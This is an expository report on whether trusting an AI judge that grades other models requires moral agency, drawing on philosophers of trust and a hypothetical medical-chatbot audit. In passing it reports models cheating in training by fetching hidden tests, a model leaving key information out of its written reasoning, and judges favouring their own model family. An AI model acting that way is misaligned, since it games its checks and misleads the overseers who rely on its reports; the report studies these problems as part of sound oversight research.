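# Does Trusting an AI Judge Require It to Be a Morally Responsible Agent?

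## What an AI judge does and what it means to trust one

An AI judge is an AI system that evaluates the behaviour or outputs of other AI systems. It is usually a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots. A developer gives it a record of what another model did and a written standard, called the *rubric*. The judge returns a *verdict*, such as "this answer is harmful" or a score from 1 to 10. Some judges also refine the rubric they apply. The term *judge-agent* covers AI judges whether or not they do this.

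Developers began using judge-agents because human grading is slow and expensive, and the number of tests kept growing, according to *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The post also warns that some studies have found that judge models give higher grades to outputs from their own model family and can favour long answers or a particular style. Anyone who plans to act on a judge-agent's verdicts therefore has reason to ask first how good it is at the particular task.

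### What developers use judges for

The most elaborate use is auditing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published in September with two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes an audit that AI systems carried out almost entirely. Two investigator models put the new model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, using some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios that covered attempts at misuse, openings for misbehaviour and ordinary work. An older model, Claude Mythos 5, then judged each session, scoring it on several dozen dimensions, including fraud, flattery of the user and false claims to have finished a task. Claude Mythos 5 was also one of the two investigators, so it scored some sessions that it had run itself. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute size depends on which scenarios were used.

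AI judges also monitor training. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read samples from every step of the new model's training and look for attempts to cheat by getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task. On a large family of coding exercises, the judge found that cheating had succeeded in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. In a more experimental use, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the report's section on alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) was a fair summary. The model answered yes, with reservations about what the draft left out, and Anthropic published the answer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists comparable methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

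Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the model being judged. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice. A developer takes single rules from a long document of principles, asks a judge model whether a response breaks each one, and combines the verdicts into a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Mistakes matter more here than in an audit, because a wrong verdict repeated often enough in training changes what the model does, rather than only giving people a false picture of it.

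### Testing behaviour and settling the standard

All these uses involve *testing*, which means comparing behaviour with a standard that someone has already fixed. For example, the judge checks whether the chatbot named a dose or whether the coding agent opened the file with the answers in it. A judge-agent may also have the job of *settling the standard*, or working out what the rubric's words mean in practice. It may have to decide whether naming a dose to a worried parent is harmful, and whether it matters that the parent asked three times.

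Testing is much easier to hand over to an AI than settling a standard, because there is often something to compare the result with. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider such work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix has worked, so the result doesn't depend on a fallible person's judgment. No such benchmark exists for the meaning of "harmful", and whoever settles a standard produces the measure that later tests will use.

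The tasks are easy to distinguish in principle but much harder to distinguish in practice. Liao and colleagues gave six judge models 57 rules, simplified from the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. In one conversation, a user asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin, a sleep aid, and the AI replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. One rule forbids regulated advice, such as medical advice. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged a violation when given only that rule, but found none when given all 57. In extracts from its reasoning that Liao and colleagues published on the project's website, the judge concluded from the single rule that the reply "crosses from general information into regulated medical advice", but noted at most a minor concern about a missing disclaimer when it had the full set.

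This judge was instructed to test, not to interpret, yet its verdict still depended on how it read "regulated advice", and that reading changed with the other rules it was given. The melatonin case was not an isolated one. Across 500 conversations, the share in which a judge's verdict on the whole set of rules contradicted its rule-by-rule verdicts rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. As Liao and colleagues point out, courts also read a provision in light of those around it, but they do so openly and by stated principles. Here it happened inside the model's reasoning, where the people who wrote the rules would not see it.

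Settling standards is already partly automated. The same researchers built a pipeline that repeatedly revises a set of rules, without changing the judge model, until the judge's verdicts agree with one another more often. Agreement is a modest goal, since a judge could be consistent and still be too lenient in every case.

### A medical chatbot and 10,000 conversations

From here on, this report uses one hypothetical example. A laboratory has built a new medical chatbot and has 10,000 of its conversations with users. The laboratory gives them to a judge-agent, asks which contain harmful advice, and lets the judge refine the rubric as it goes.

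The laboratory wants a judge because a doctor reading full time, at five minutes a conversation, would need about five months to read all the conversations. Suppose the judge's rubric forbids "advice likely to injure the user". The judge soon reaches a conversation like the one about melatonin. The rubric doesn't cover children, or advice that is probably fine but leaves out the suggestion to see a doctor. So the judge adds a rule that recommending a course of any sleep aid for a child without mentioning a doctor counts as harmful. From then on it flags every conversation of that type.

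The laboratory ends up with a list of flagged conversations and a rubric that differs from the one it wrote. It can at least partly test the list by having doctors read a sample. The new rubric is harder to test because doctors may disagree about the line the judge added, and if the judge had added a more permissive line, it would have reached verdicts that fit that one equally well. If a sampled verdict looks wrong, the laboratory must also work out whether the judge misapplied a good rule or correctly applied a bad one.

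### Depending on work that nobody has checked

A family doctor sends a blood sample to a hospital laboratory, gets back a potassium level, and changes the patient's medicine based on the result. She would be a worse doctor if she insisted on repeating every analysis herself. Her belief about the potassium level rests on work by others that she has not checked, a common condition that philosophers call *epistemic dependence*. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) traces the current discussion to the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in the 1980s that members of a research team know many things only because they trust colleagues to have done their part properly.

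The laboratory with the chatbot depends on its judge in this way for every conversation that no person has read. Real laboratories are in a similar position. For its September report, Anthropic had experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, but the evaluations generated tens of thousands.

Dependence is more troubling when someone could not check the work even if she had the time. The doctor may know little about how the analyser measures potassium. The process is *opaque* to her, meaning that she does not know everything about it that is relevant to whether the result is right. She could still learn this, or ask the technician who knows. Koskinen borrows a distinction from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulation, between this kind of opacity, which learning can remove, and *essential opacity*. A process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the sort of being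 they are, they cannot know all the steps that bear on its result. In 2009, Humphreys thought that scientific simulations were already essentially opaque, because they were too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow.

The definition is narrow. It is relative to a knower, so a process might be essentially opaque to humans but not to some other kind of mind. A process can also meet the definition when people know many of the relevant steps, as long as they cannot know *all* of them. Secrecy alone does not meet it. If a bank refuses to disclose how its software makes loan decisions, its customers don't know how the process works, but they could learn through disclosure and some study.

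Koskinen holds that many AI applications now in use are essentially opaque, even to their developers. One of her examples involves image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small printed patch that looks like a jumble of colours to people but led classifiers to label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. It is not entirely clear why the patch works, but developers who know about it can guard against it. People can therefore find a fault in an opaque process, and do something about it, without fully understanding the process.

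Unlike classifiers, language models can write out reasons for a verdict. Those reasons are evidence, but they may not accurately record how the model reached the verdict. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a 2026 piece of journalism, reports that Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had left key information it used out of its written reasoning. So a sensible medical argument accompanying a verdict does not make the judge transparent.

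### Trust, reliance and responsibility

To *rely* on someone or something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as needed. People rely on chairs, on the weather and on each other. Most philosophers who write on the subject think that trust is more than reliance, and a standard way to show the difference is to compare how people react when each fails. Someone whose shelf collapses under a vase may be disappointed in the shelf, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it, whereas it would make sense to feel betrayed by a friend who broke a promise to look after the vase.

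We can rely on people, as we rely on things, without trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work and lets someone else finish it. The person who eats the leftovers relies on the colleague but has no complaint on a day when there are none. Once the two have agreed to eat together, the colleague owes an apology if the lunchbox is empty. For Hawley, trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment. Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s shaped the debate, instead located the difference in the goodwill of the person trusted.

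Accounts of trust therefore range from *thick* to *thin*. On a thick account, trust has moral or emotional content, and it is appropriate only toward someone capable of goodwill or of treating another's dependence as a reason to act. On a thin account, trust is little more than reliance backed by a belief that things will go as expected, so a person can trust a machine. Neither term implies praise or blame. Good evidence of reliability is enough for the laboratory to trust its judge-agent on a thin account, but no amount of it is enough on a thick account if the judge lacks the required capacities.

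On most thick accounts, the right sort of thing to trust is a morally responsible agent. *Moral agency* is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be rightly held responsible for what one does. If a nurse notices a dangerous prescription and says nothing because her shift is ending, other people can blame her, and she owes the patient an explanation. If an infusion pump's alarm fails, the pump is defective, and any blame goes to whoever built or maintained it. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Koskinen discusses, made this point about the Hubble space telescope. The telescope and its staff produce knowledge together, but praise and blame go only to the staff, which is enough to identify them as the agents in the system.

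What follows assumes that present AI systems are not moral agents. Most parties to the debate, including Koskinen, assume this too, but it is open to dispute. The answer depends largely on what moral agency requires. Giere tied agency to consciousness as well as to intention and responsibility, and anyone who agrees will want evidence of consciousness before calling a judge-agent responsible. Someone who thinks moral agency requires only acting in response to moral reasons may be less sure that present systems lack it. Karen Jones, who defends a fairly thick account of trust, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which allows that an artificial agent could be trusted. Koskinen's main examples are simulations and image classifiers, which differ considerably from a system that argues for its verdicts and amends its own rubric. These abilities don't prove that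 a judge-agent is responsible, but they do mean that the assumption needs more defence for a judge-agent than for a telescope. If the assumption is false, the objection that a judge-agent cannot be trusted because it lacks responsibility loses its premise.

People who have to decide about judge-agents cannot wait for that dispute to end, and they have little guidance. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public test of whether a model is fit to do safety research on its own, and no agreement on what "good enough" would mean. The question is whether an AI judge must be a morally responsible agent before anyone can trust its verdicts, or whether something less is enough for the purposes that trust serves. The report first covers Koskinen's case for requiring responsibility, then accounts of trust that require less, then the argument that a judge needs only to handle cases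 the rules leave open, behave predictably and accept correction. It then takes each purpose in turn: accepting verdicts unchecked, deciding unclear cases, relying on the judge to behave the same way outside tests, and correcting errors, which includes finding someone to answer for them.

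## The case that only a responsible agent can be trusted

On thick accounts of trust, the trusted party must meet some further condition. Annette Baier requires goodwill, Katherine Hawley requires a commitment, and Karen Jones requires a certain response to being counted on. A judge-agent has a different difficulty with each of these conditions.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier observes that she cannot guard her stamp collection all day or take her rubber tree along when she travels. She has to leave them with someone, and whoever looks after them can also harm them. On her account, trusting that person means relying on his goodwill. Her later lecture, *Trust*, describes trust as including a belief in the person's competence as well as his goodwill. Neither competence nor predictability is enough on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Baier's view,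 someone may fully expect another person to act selfishly, and depend on his doing so, without trusting him.

For the laboratory with 10,000 chatbot conversations, this would mean that the judge must in some sense care about the laboratory or the patients. Correctly identifying the harmful conversations is poor evidence of such care, because a judge with no goodwill could get every conversation right, and a kind but tired doctor could get hundreds wrong. On Baier's account, the laboratory could therefore measure accuracy for years without learning whether the judge is fit to be trusted.

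Jones's 2012 account, which Koskinen quotes, is more specific. A trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her to do something as a reason to do it, and that reason motivates her. If the laboratory tells the judge that doctors will act on its verdicts without rereading the conversations, and the judge then flags more borderline cases, it may be responding to the doctors' dependence or only producing different output for different input. Its written reasoning may mention the doctors, but that is not a reliable record of what led to the verdict. Jones's condition is harder to rule out for an AI judge than Baier's, because it concerns how a reason works in deliberation rather than warmth toward anyone, but it is no easier to confirm.

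On Hawley's account, trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to meet it. Neither attitude fits when there is no commitment, so if a judge-agent has none, a laboratory that rejects it because of its error rate is not distrusting it. A judge-agent can write that it will apply the rubric consistently, but whether this commits it to doing so depends on whether it can have obligations to anyone, which is the point in dispute.

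Someone who argues that the laboratory merely relies on the model but trusts the company that sells it may have to name particular people whom the laboratory trusts. The company can make commitments, but Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them.

### Ryan's argument that AI can only be relied on

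These conditions are demanding, but it takes a further argument to show that AI fails them. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives one in response to a European Commission expert group, which had said that people should trust AI technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it.

Ryan sorts accounts of trust into rational, affective and normative ones. All of them involve confidence that the other party will do something, a belief that it is competent, and vulnerability if it fails. The rational account requires nothing more, because it treats trust as a prediction and the other party's motives as irrelevant. The affective account, which Ryan takes from Baier and Jones, adds goodwill. The normative account adds that the trusted party should act from a commitment to the relationship and be open to blame if it doesn't. Failure can amount to betrayal on both the affective and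 normative accounts. Ryan grants that AI can meet the shared conditions. He argues that it fails the affective account because it feels nothing, so nothing it does matters to it, and the normative account because it cannot bear moral responsibility for its actions.

That leaves the rational account, and Ryan denies that it describes trust at all. He uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be strange to say that they trust him. Ryan also notes that trust does not simply follow past performance, since people sometimes trust those with a poor record, as when former enemies make a peace treaty.

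The employer example illustrates the difference between trust and reliance well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that prediction is a poor substitute for trust. The women have a predictive reason to worry about his motives, because his behaviour would change if the sanctions went away. So the example may show only that a forecast based on past conduct is worse than one that also considers what produces that conduct. Ryan needs a case in which the forecast is as good as it could be and something important is still missing.

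Ryan's description of AI is also out of date. He considers only systems built for limited tasks, and he calls their apparent emotions pre-defined and programmed responses. Nobody programs a language model's replies one by one. That doesn't show that such a model feels anything, but anyone who denies that it does now needs a different argument from his.

The stronger part of Ryan's case concerns human responsibility. If a carmaker could blame a crash on the car's own decisions, he argues, it would have less reason to build the car carefully, and calling an AI trustworthy encourages that kind of excuse. He makes a similar point about eBay, whose users may trust the company to deal with fraud but only rely on its software, however closely the two work together. This supports holding the makers and users of a judge-agent responsible for harm, but it doesn't show that their reliance on it is unjustified.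 A supporter of a thin account of trust could accept everything Ryan says about feeling and blame and reply that reliance was all she wanted.

### Koskinen's argument from science

Koskinen tries to show that reliance is not enough, at least in one practice that matters a great deal. She draws on philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together, and she gives the name *necessary trust view* to a position that most of them share. Her argument, put as a series of premises, runs like this:

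1. Scientists depend on one another's work and often cannot check it, for lack of time or of expertise.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only within relations of trust that the scientific community controls, for example through training and peer review.
3. This trust is moral, so its proper objects are agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
4. A scientist may depend on an instrument that is opaque to her if someone who understands it answers for it, and if she can trust that person.
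5. Many AI applications are essentially opaque. Nobody understands them well enough to answer for them in full, and they cannot answer for themselves.

If all this is right, scientists now depend on AI in a way that the accepted view of trust in science cannot justify. Koskinen calls such applications very useful and does not tell scientists to stop using them. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of what scientists are doing when they use them. She does not conclude that an AI application must itself be a moral agent, because by premise 4 it would be enough for a suitable person to stand behind it. But she thinks no such person exists.

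Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Hardwig thought that much of what anyone knows rests ultimately on the trustworthiness of colleagues. He argued that either only the group knows the result of a large collaboration, or its members know it partly on trust.

The word "controlled" in premise 2 separates scientific trust from the kind Baier had in mind. She compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. If a woman secretly follows her friend's car to make sure that he drives straight home, she has stopped trusting him to do it. Scientific trust can survive checking. Susann Wagenknecht, one of Koskinen's main sources, observes that scientists do not trust blindly or completely. Part of what they trust colleagues to do is keep records that would let others check the work later. So a laboratory that has doctors reread a sample of conversations would be doing what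 trust requires in Koskinen's sense, even if it might be giving up trust in Baier's.

But controls cannot fully replace trust, because people have to carry them out. Editors who send a manuscript to an anonymous reviewer count on her to read it properly and report honestly. They could ask someone else to check her work, but then they would depend on that person.

Premise 3 rests largely on how scientists can wrong each other. *Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises Hardwig's 1991 paper: before taking an expert's word, a listener must judge that the expert is truthful, competent and conscientious, and is not misled about the limits of her own knowledge.

 

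Honesty is on the list because skill does not guarantee it. A physicist who invents data may be excellent at physics, and tests of his ability would not expose him. Karen Frost-Arnold adds that scientists also take a risk when they share drafts and materials, so they must believe that their colleagues won't steal or plagiarise them. Torsten Wilholt extends the point to colleagues' value judgements in research. Koskinen argues that "reliance" is too weak a word for any of this.

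Premise 4 explains why microscopes never caused the same trouble. When people cross a bridge, they trust the engineers and builders rather than the bridge. Similarly, a biologist who doesn't know how her sequencing machine works trusts its designers, who do. In depending on the machine, she is depending on other scientists. According to premise 5, this is no longer true when a machine is essentially opaque.

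Koskinen considers whether treating the scientist and the AI as a single agent, with the human part taking responsibility for the whole, would avoid the problem. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow such agents only if the human can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist will notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may not notice an equally serious error that looks less absurd. Andy Clark drops the requirement, arguing that nobody monitors their own memory in this way either. Koskinen answers that science is stricter than everyday life, and that historians, for example, question recollections offered as evidence because they know how memory fails.

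### Why tests of reliability do not satisfy her

The obvious response is to test the AI. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen agrees that this describes current practice well. She mainly objects that their account doesn't separate trust from reliance and leaves out responsibility, so the scientists still depend on an opaque process that nobody can answer for.

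As it stands, this complaint will persuade only people who already accept premises 2 and 3. Someone who thinks reliability is enough will not mind that an account of reliability leaves out responsibility. Koskinen gives two better reasons elsewhere in the paper. The first is that an instrument can have value judgements built into it. A classifier that screens scans may miss few tumours only because it raises many false alarms. Testing can measure both rates, but it can't establish whether the trade-off is acceptable. Somebody has to defend that choice, and with an opaque system there may be nobody who knows it was made.

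The other reason is that an opaque AI's claims may lack independent justification. Scientists' minds are opaque too, but a scientist cannot defend a claim by saying that it came to her. She has to give grounds that others can examine, and these need not resemble the thinking that led her to the claim. With an opaque AI, there may be only a rough reconstruction of what the system did. Koskinen accepts that the problem disappears if researchers use the AI to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means.

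### Peters, Koskinen and Peters again

Peters (2024) published the first reply, *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, in January of that year. He accepts that science needs trust between responsible agents, so he does not dispute premises 1 to 3, but he does dispute premise 5. He argues partly that much AI is not opaque, since simple statistical models are fully explicable and often perform as well as complex ones on well-structured data. This limits the scope of Koskinen's conclusion but helps little with judge-agents, because no simple statistical model can assess a conversation about a child's medicine.

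Peters's more important objection is that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean two things. It might require fully understanding how the system works inside, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Premise 5 depends on the first, more demanding sense, which Peters thinks nobody should accept.

One of his two examples is a three-year-old, whose brain is more complex than any existing AI. The child's parents often have no idea why he does what he does, yet they are responsible for the damage he causes. This shows that people can be responsible for what they don't understand, but it is the wrong kind of responsibility for Koskinen's concern, which is whether others may accept what a system reports. Parents who pay for a broken window don't give anyone a reason to believe their son's story about how it broke.

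The example of the researcher is a more serious problem for Koskinen, who concedes that researchers are not fully transparent to themselves. If answering for a conclusion required knowing everything that produced it, no researcher could answer even for her own. Even if a researcher, unlike an instrument, is an agent and needs nobody else to answer for her, Koskinen must still explain why a person can take responsibility for her own opaque thinking but not for an opaque tool.

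Koskinen's answer appeared in May 2024, and Peters quotes its main passages in *Living with Uncertainty*. Koskinen argues that someone must be able to describe, on request, the basis of the classifications and the criteria for individual ones. She says human scientists can publicly provide what their colleagues need to evaluate a conclusion, but tools that explain an AI's output after the fact cannot. This version of premise 5 is more defensible because it requires criteria that other people can assess, rather than complete knowledge of a mechanism.

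Koskinen also answered Peters's objection, made in January, that her view frees developers from responsibility. He had argued that if nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque system, companies could use its opacity as an excuse. Koskinen replied that developers are still morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools for which they cannot take *informed epistemic responsibility*, meaning that they cannot vouch for the grounds of the results. This seems right, since a company may be to blame for selling a tool that nobody can vouch for.

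In his second reply, in June 2024, Peters tries to show that developers have epistemic responsibility as well. They choose the training data, attack the model to find its weaknesses, and retrain it when they find that it uses the wrong features. They therefore shape the grounds of its classifications, even though they cannot list all of those grounds. Some uncertainty remains, as it always does in empirical science. Peters suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so AI-based research might deserve some trust, though somewhat less than purely human research.

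Peters also asks Koskinen what colleagues "need" to evaluate a conclusion. If they need an accurate account of everything that went on inside the scientist, no human can provide it, and if they don't, opacity is no longer the problem. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She points to the plaques, mentions her training on thousands of scans, and cites her record of accuracy. Software can offer much the same for an opaque classifier. Some programs estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the result, and developers can check the estimate by masking those parts and seeing whether performance falls.

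The neuroradiologist example supports Peters less than he supposes. Her training and record are evidence of her reliability, which Koskinen said was not enough. The plaques are the only ground that a colleague can assess by looking at the scan, and the colleague can then ask why they support this diagnosis rather than another. A map of the influential parts of an image does not answer that question. Peters admits that no single explanation method is foolproof and that current methods may need much more work. He has shown that nobody should demand full transparency and that opaque AI could in principle meet a more reasonable demand, though whether it does depends on the system.

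### Ortmann and the protein predictor

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, the philosopher Jakob Ortmann (2025) argues that relying on an opaque system requires reliability, not trust. On his account, researchers must have established empirically that the system is reliable in the context in question, and those researchers must deserve trust. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, even though no one can list everything the network learned in training.

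People could still test AlphaFold2. In 2020 it entered a competition that used proteins whose shapes laboratories had recently determined by experiment but not yet made public. The network could not have copied the answers, and anyone who understood the competition could see how close its predictions were to the measured shapes.

Ortmann disputes premise 4. He keeps the idea that a trustworthy person must stand behind the instrument, but holds that this person has to understand the test rather than the network. The counterexample seems to succeed for claims like "this protein has this shape", because people can compare the prediction with a fact and explain the comparison in public. Most of the necessary trust view survives, since scientists still depend morally on whoever ran the test and reported it honestly.

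The phrase "for the context in question" is important, though. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that researchers have not tested most of AlphaFold's predictions. Researchers take these predictions at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. This may be reasonable when new proteins resemble those AlphaFold was tested on, but somebody has to judge whether they do.

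*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) concedes more to Ortmann than earlier objections do. It allows that reliability may suffice for knowledge, but objects that science also aims at understanding. When scientists depend on a human expert, someone in their community understands the result, and others can question, challenge and hold that person accountable. When no human understands an AI's output, the community lacks that understanding. The laboratory could accept this if it wanted only to know which conversations were harmful, but it would have more trouble if it also wanted to know why, so that it could repair the chatbot.

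Philosophers have had much the same argument outside science. Baron holds that good inductive evidence can make it appropriate to trust an AI that nobody can explain. Fan replies that its opacity rules this out. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

### From instruments to judges

A judge-agent built on a large language model is at least as opaque as an image classifier, so premise 5 applies to it if it applies to anything. Premise 4 is harder to apply because it was written for instruments, and a judge-agent is not clearly one. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that deep learning systems share features with both scientific instruments and human experts, but that the grounds for believing either reliable do not carry over to these systems. Judge-agents make his point clearer, because the laboratory calibrates its judge against a sample,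 as it would an instrument, and reads its reasons, as it would an expert's.

AI judges are in one respect easier to deal with than Koskinen's examples, because people can check some of their verdicts independently. Suppose a judge flags a conversation because the chatbot recommended ten times the normal dose of a painkiller. A doctor can confirm this with the transcript and a reference book, and her grounds don't depend on how the judge works. Her check meets Koskinen's demand for public justification, just as scientists' tests do when an AI suggests a hypothesis.

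But this works only for verdicts that somebody reads. If the judge flags 300 conversations and doctors reread those 300, the judge has only made suggestions to them. The laboratory's only reason to think the other 9,700 are harmless is that the judge did not flag them. A missed danger is likely to be among these, and nobody has a reason to look at it.

The judge also does a job that, on the necessary trust view, belongs to people. A judge-agent is less like a telescope, which supplies data, than like the scientists who review what the telescope's users make of the data. Koskinen quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg on the wide network of people who "police" a community of knowers, and she says that trust in them is necessarily moral. On her view, replacing a reviewer with an AI should therefore be more troubling than replacing a microscope with one, because it removes a responsible person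 from the checks that were supposed to make other kinds of dependence acceptable.

How much it matters if a judge-agent is not a moral agent depends on why reviewers need to be moral agents. Hardwig and Frost-Arnold were worried about fraud, carelessness and theft. A judge-agent has no career to advance by stealing the chatbot's ideas, but it can have faults that resemble a reviewer's, such as leniency toward models of its own family. The laboratory needs the judge to be free of these faults, but the arguments from scientific misconduct do not settle whether it also needs the judge to avoid them out of a sense of duty. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) sets a requirement between these two, that AI systems people depend on for knowledge be competent and falsifiable and show virtues such as honesty and conscientiousness in their behaviour.

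Ortmann's solution carries over to testing AI judges. Doctors can label a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, compare their labels with those verdicts, and take responsibility for the comparison. But the result may not apply to the judge's next use. A judge that agrees with doctors about overdoses may be poor at spotting bad advice about grief. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have often taken markers of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they did not suit, and that AI tools for evaluating science are especially prone to this.

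The other danger is that people no longer take part in the testing. If a second AI labels the sample and a third confirms that the second is accurate, the laboratory has plenty of evidence but not the trustworthy researchers on whom Ortmann's argument relies. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* considers whether AI systems might one day join the scientific community. It notes that communities decide who has the standing to be held responsible, and that they have changed those decisions before. Even if AI systems did join, it argues, humans should keep checking until they can confirm the systems' reliability and aims without the help of AI.

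The laboratory's judge decided part of what counts as harmful when it added its rule about sleep aids for children, whereas AlphaFold2 had no part in deciding what counts as the right shape for a protein. Koskinen says that it makes no sense to trust an instrument's value judgements, since an instrument cannot take responsibility for them. Such judgements were a by-product of classifiers' work, but they are part of what the laboratory asked its judge to provide.

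Even so, the new rule is written in English, so a doctor at the laboratory can read it, ask whether it would flag too many harmless conversations, and adopt it or reject it. If she adopts it, she can explain and defend it without knowing how the judge arrived at it. She cannot do this for an interpretation that the judge never writes down, like the shifting sense of "regulated advice" in the melatonin case. She would first have to compare verdicts to discover that the judge had adopted a standard at all.

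## Accounts of trust that do not require a moral agent

Baier, Jones and Hawley began with trust between people, and their conditions for trust suit people best. Other philosophers begin with reliance in general, including reliance on ropes, cars and software, and ask what turns it into trust. They suggest a belief, an expectation about what the thing is supposed to do, or a habit of not checking. None of these requires the trusted thing to be a moral agent. If any of these suggestions is right, the laboratory could trust its judge-agent without first finding out whether the judge can be responsible for anything. It would still have to check other things, which vary between accounts.

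### Reliance with a belief attached

On the simplest thin account, a person trusts something to perform when she relies on it to do so and believes that it will. Two merchants who ship goods on credit trust each other on this account, even though each may expect the other to pay only because he wants more business. Part of the account's appeal is that it covers such cases, since self-interest can sustain cooperation as well as affection can. Ryan's rational account is of this type, and Baron's case for trusting unexplained AI, which Robertson partly defends, fits it well.

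Suppose doctors reread 500 of the 10,000 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agree with it on 480. The laboratory now has some reason to believe the verdicts on the other 9,500. On this account, believing those verdicts and acting on them is enough for trust. But calling this "trust" gives the laboratory no information beyond the 96% agreement.

The philosophers Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò say that someone has *simple trust* in a system when she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so without seeking or processing more information about whether it is up to the task. They describe a physician who works with a diagnostic program long enough to learn how well it performs and what errors it tends to make, then stops revising her opinion of it and just uses it. The laboratory would reach that point when it stopped sending samples to doctors.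 But a laboratory that had never sent any samples would also satisfy the definition, so simple trust describes a person's checking habits and leaves open whether they are wise.

### Nickel and the car that is supposed to start

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that a belief about probabilities cannot explain why people get angry at machines. If a driver thinks only that her car will very likely start, a morning when it doesn't is consistent with her belief. She might be puzzled, and she may have to revise her estimate and change her plans, but anger at the car would make sense only if she also thought that it was *supposed* to start. Nickel calls this further attitude *entitlement*. On his account, to trust something is to be willing to rely on it for something one values, while being committed to the claims that relying on it is worthwhile and that one is entitled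 to do so.

This entitlement is weaker than a right against another person. In one of Nickel's examples, he works on a manuscript all day, saves it, and considers himself entitled to find the latest version on the disk the next day. If it isn't there, he can reasonably be angry at the program, although nobody had a duty to save the file for him. Yet entitlement involves more than having something at stake. A gambler who calls heads has no reason to be angry at a coin that lands tails. She might, however, be annoyed by a coin that a vending machine fails to register, because coins are supposed to count as money.

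Some philosophers would say that the driver really trusts the manufacturer. Nickel replies that Honda's employees built the car but don't fire its ignition. The driver is relying on the ignition to fire this morning, so she must be trusting the car to do it. Similarly, the judge-agent, not the company that sells it, read the chatbot's 6,214th conversation and passed it as harmless. Nickel is right that the performance comes from the car, though the driver may also trust Honda to have built it properly, and that is the trust that matters if she seeks a refund.

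A judge-agent that tests for overdoses fits this account well. Its purpose is to flag errors like a tenfold overdose, so the laboratory can say that it was supposed to flag one, and mean more than that it probably would. But Nickel defends entitlement only as a default. People in a technological society could not get through the day if they demanded proof that every device would work, so they may rely on devices unless they have specific reasons for doubt. Developers have such reasons with judge-agents. For example, some judges are lenient toward their own model family, and the melatonin verdict changed when the judge saw more rules. A laboratory that knows about such faults is not entitled to rely on the judge by default.

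Nickel also says he is not trying to show that the attitude is legitimate "in the deepest sense". He compares the attitude with blame. Philosophers who think nobody deserves blame, because nobody has free will, still accept that blame exists. His argument gives good grounds for thinking that people hold machines to a standard, but the laboratory can't learn from it whether this judge meets one.

### Nguyen and the climbing rope

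Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* argues that to trust something fully is to rely on it without questioning it. Suppose two climbers rely on the same rope for their lives. The experienced climber, who is thinking about the next move, fully trusts the rope, but the beginner, who keeps testing it with her weight and telling herself that it will hold, does not.

For Nguyen, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning whether it will. The attitude has two layers, which he models on the philosopher Richard Holton's account of resolutions. A climber who trusts her rope is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold, and also to turn aside questions about whether to accept this. People need such attitudes because their attention is limited, and a climber who kept questioning whether the rope would hold would have less attention for the climb.

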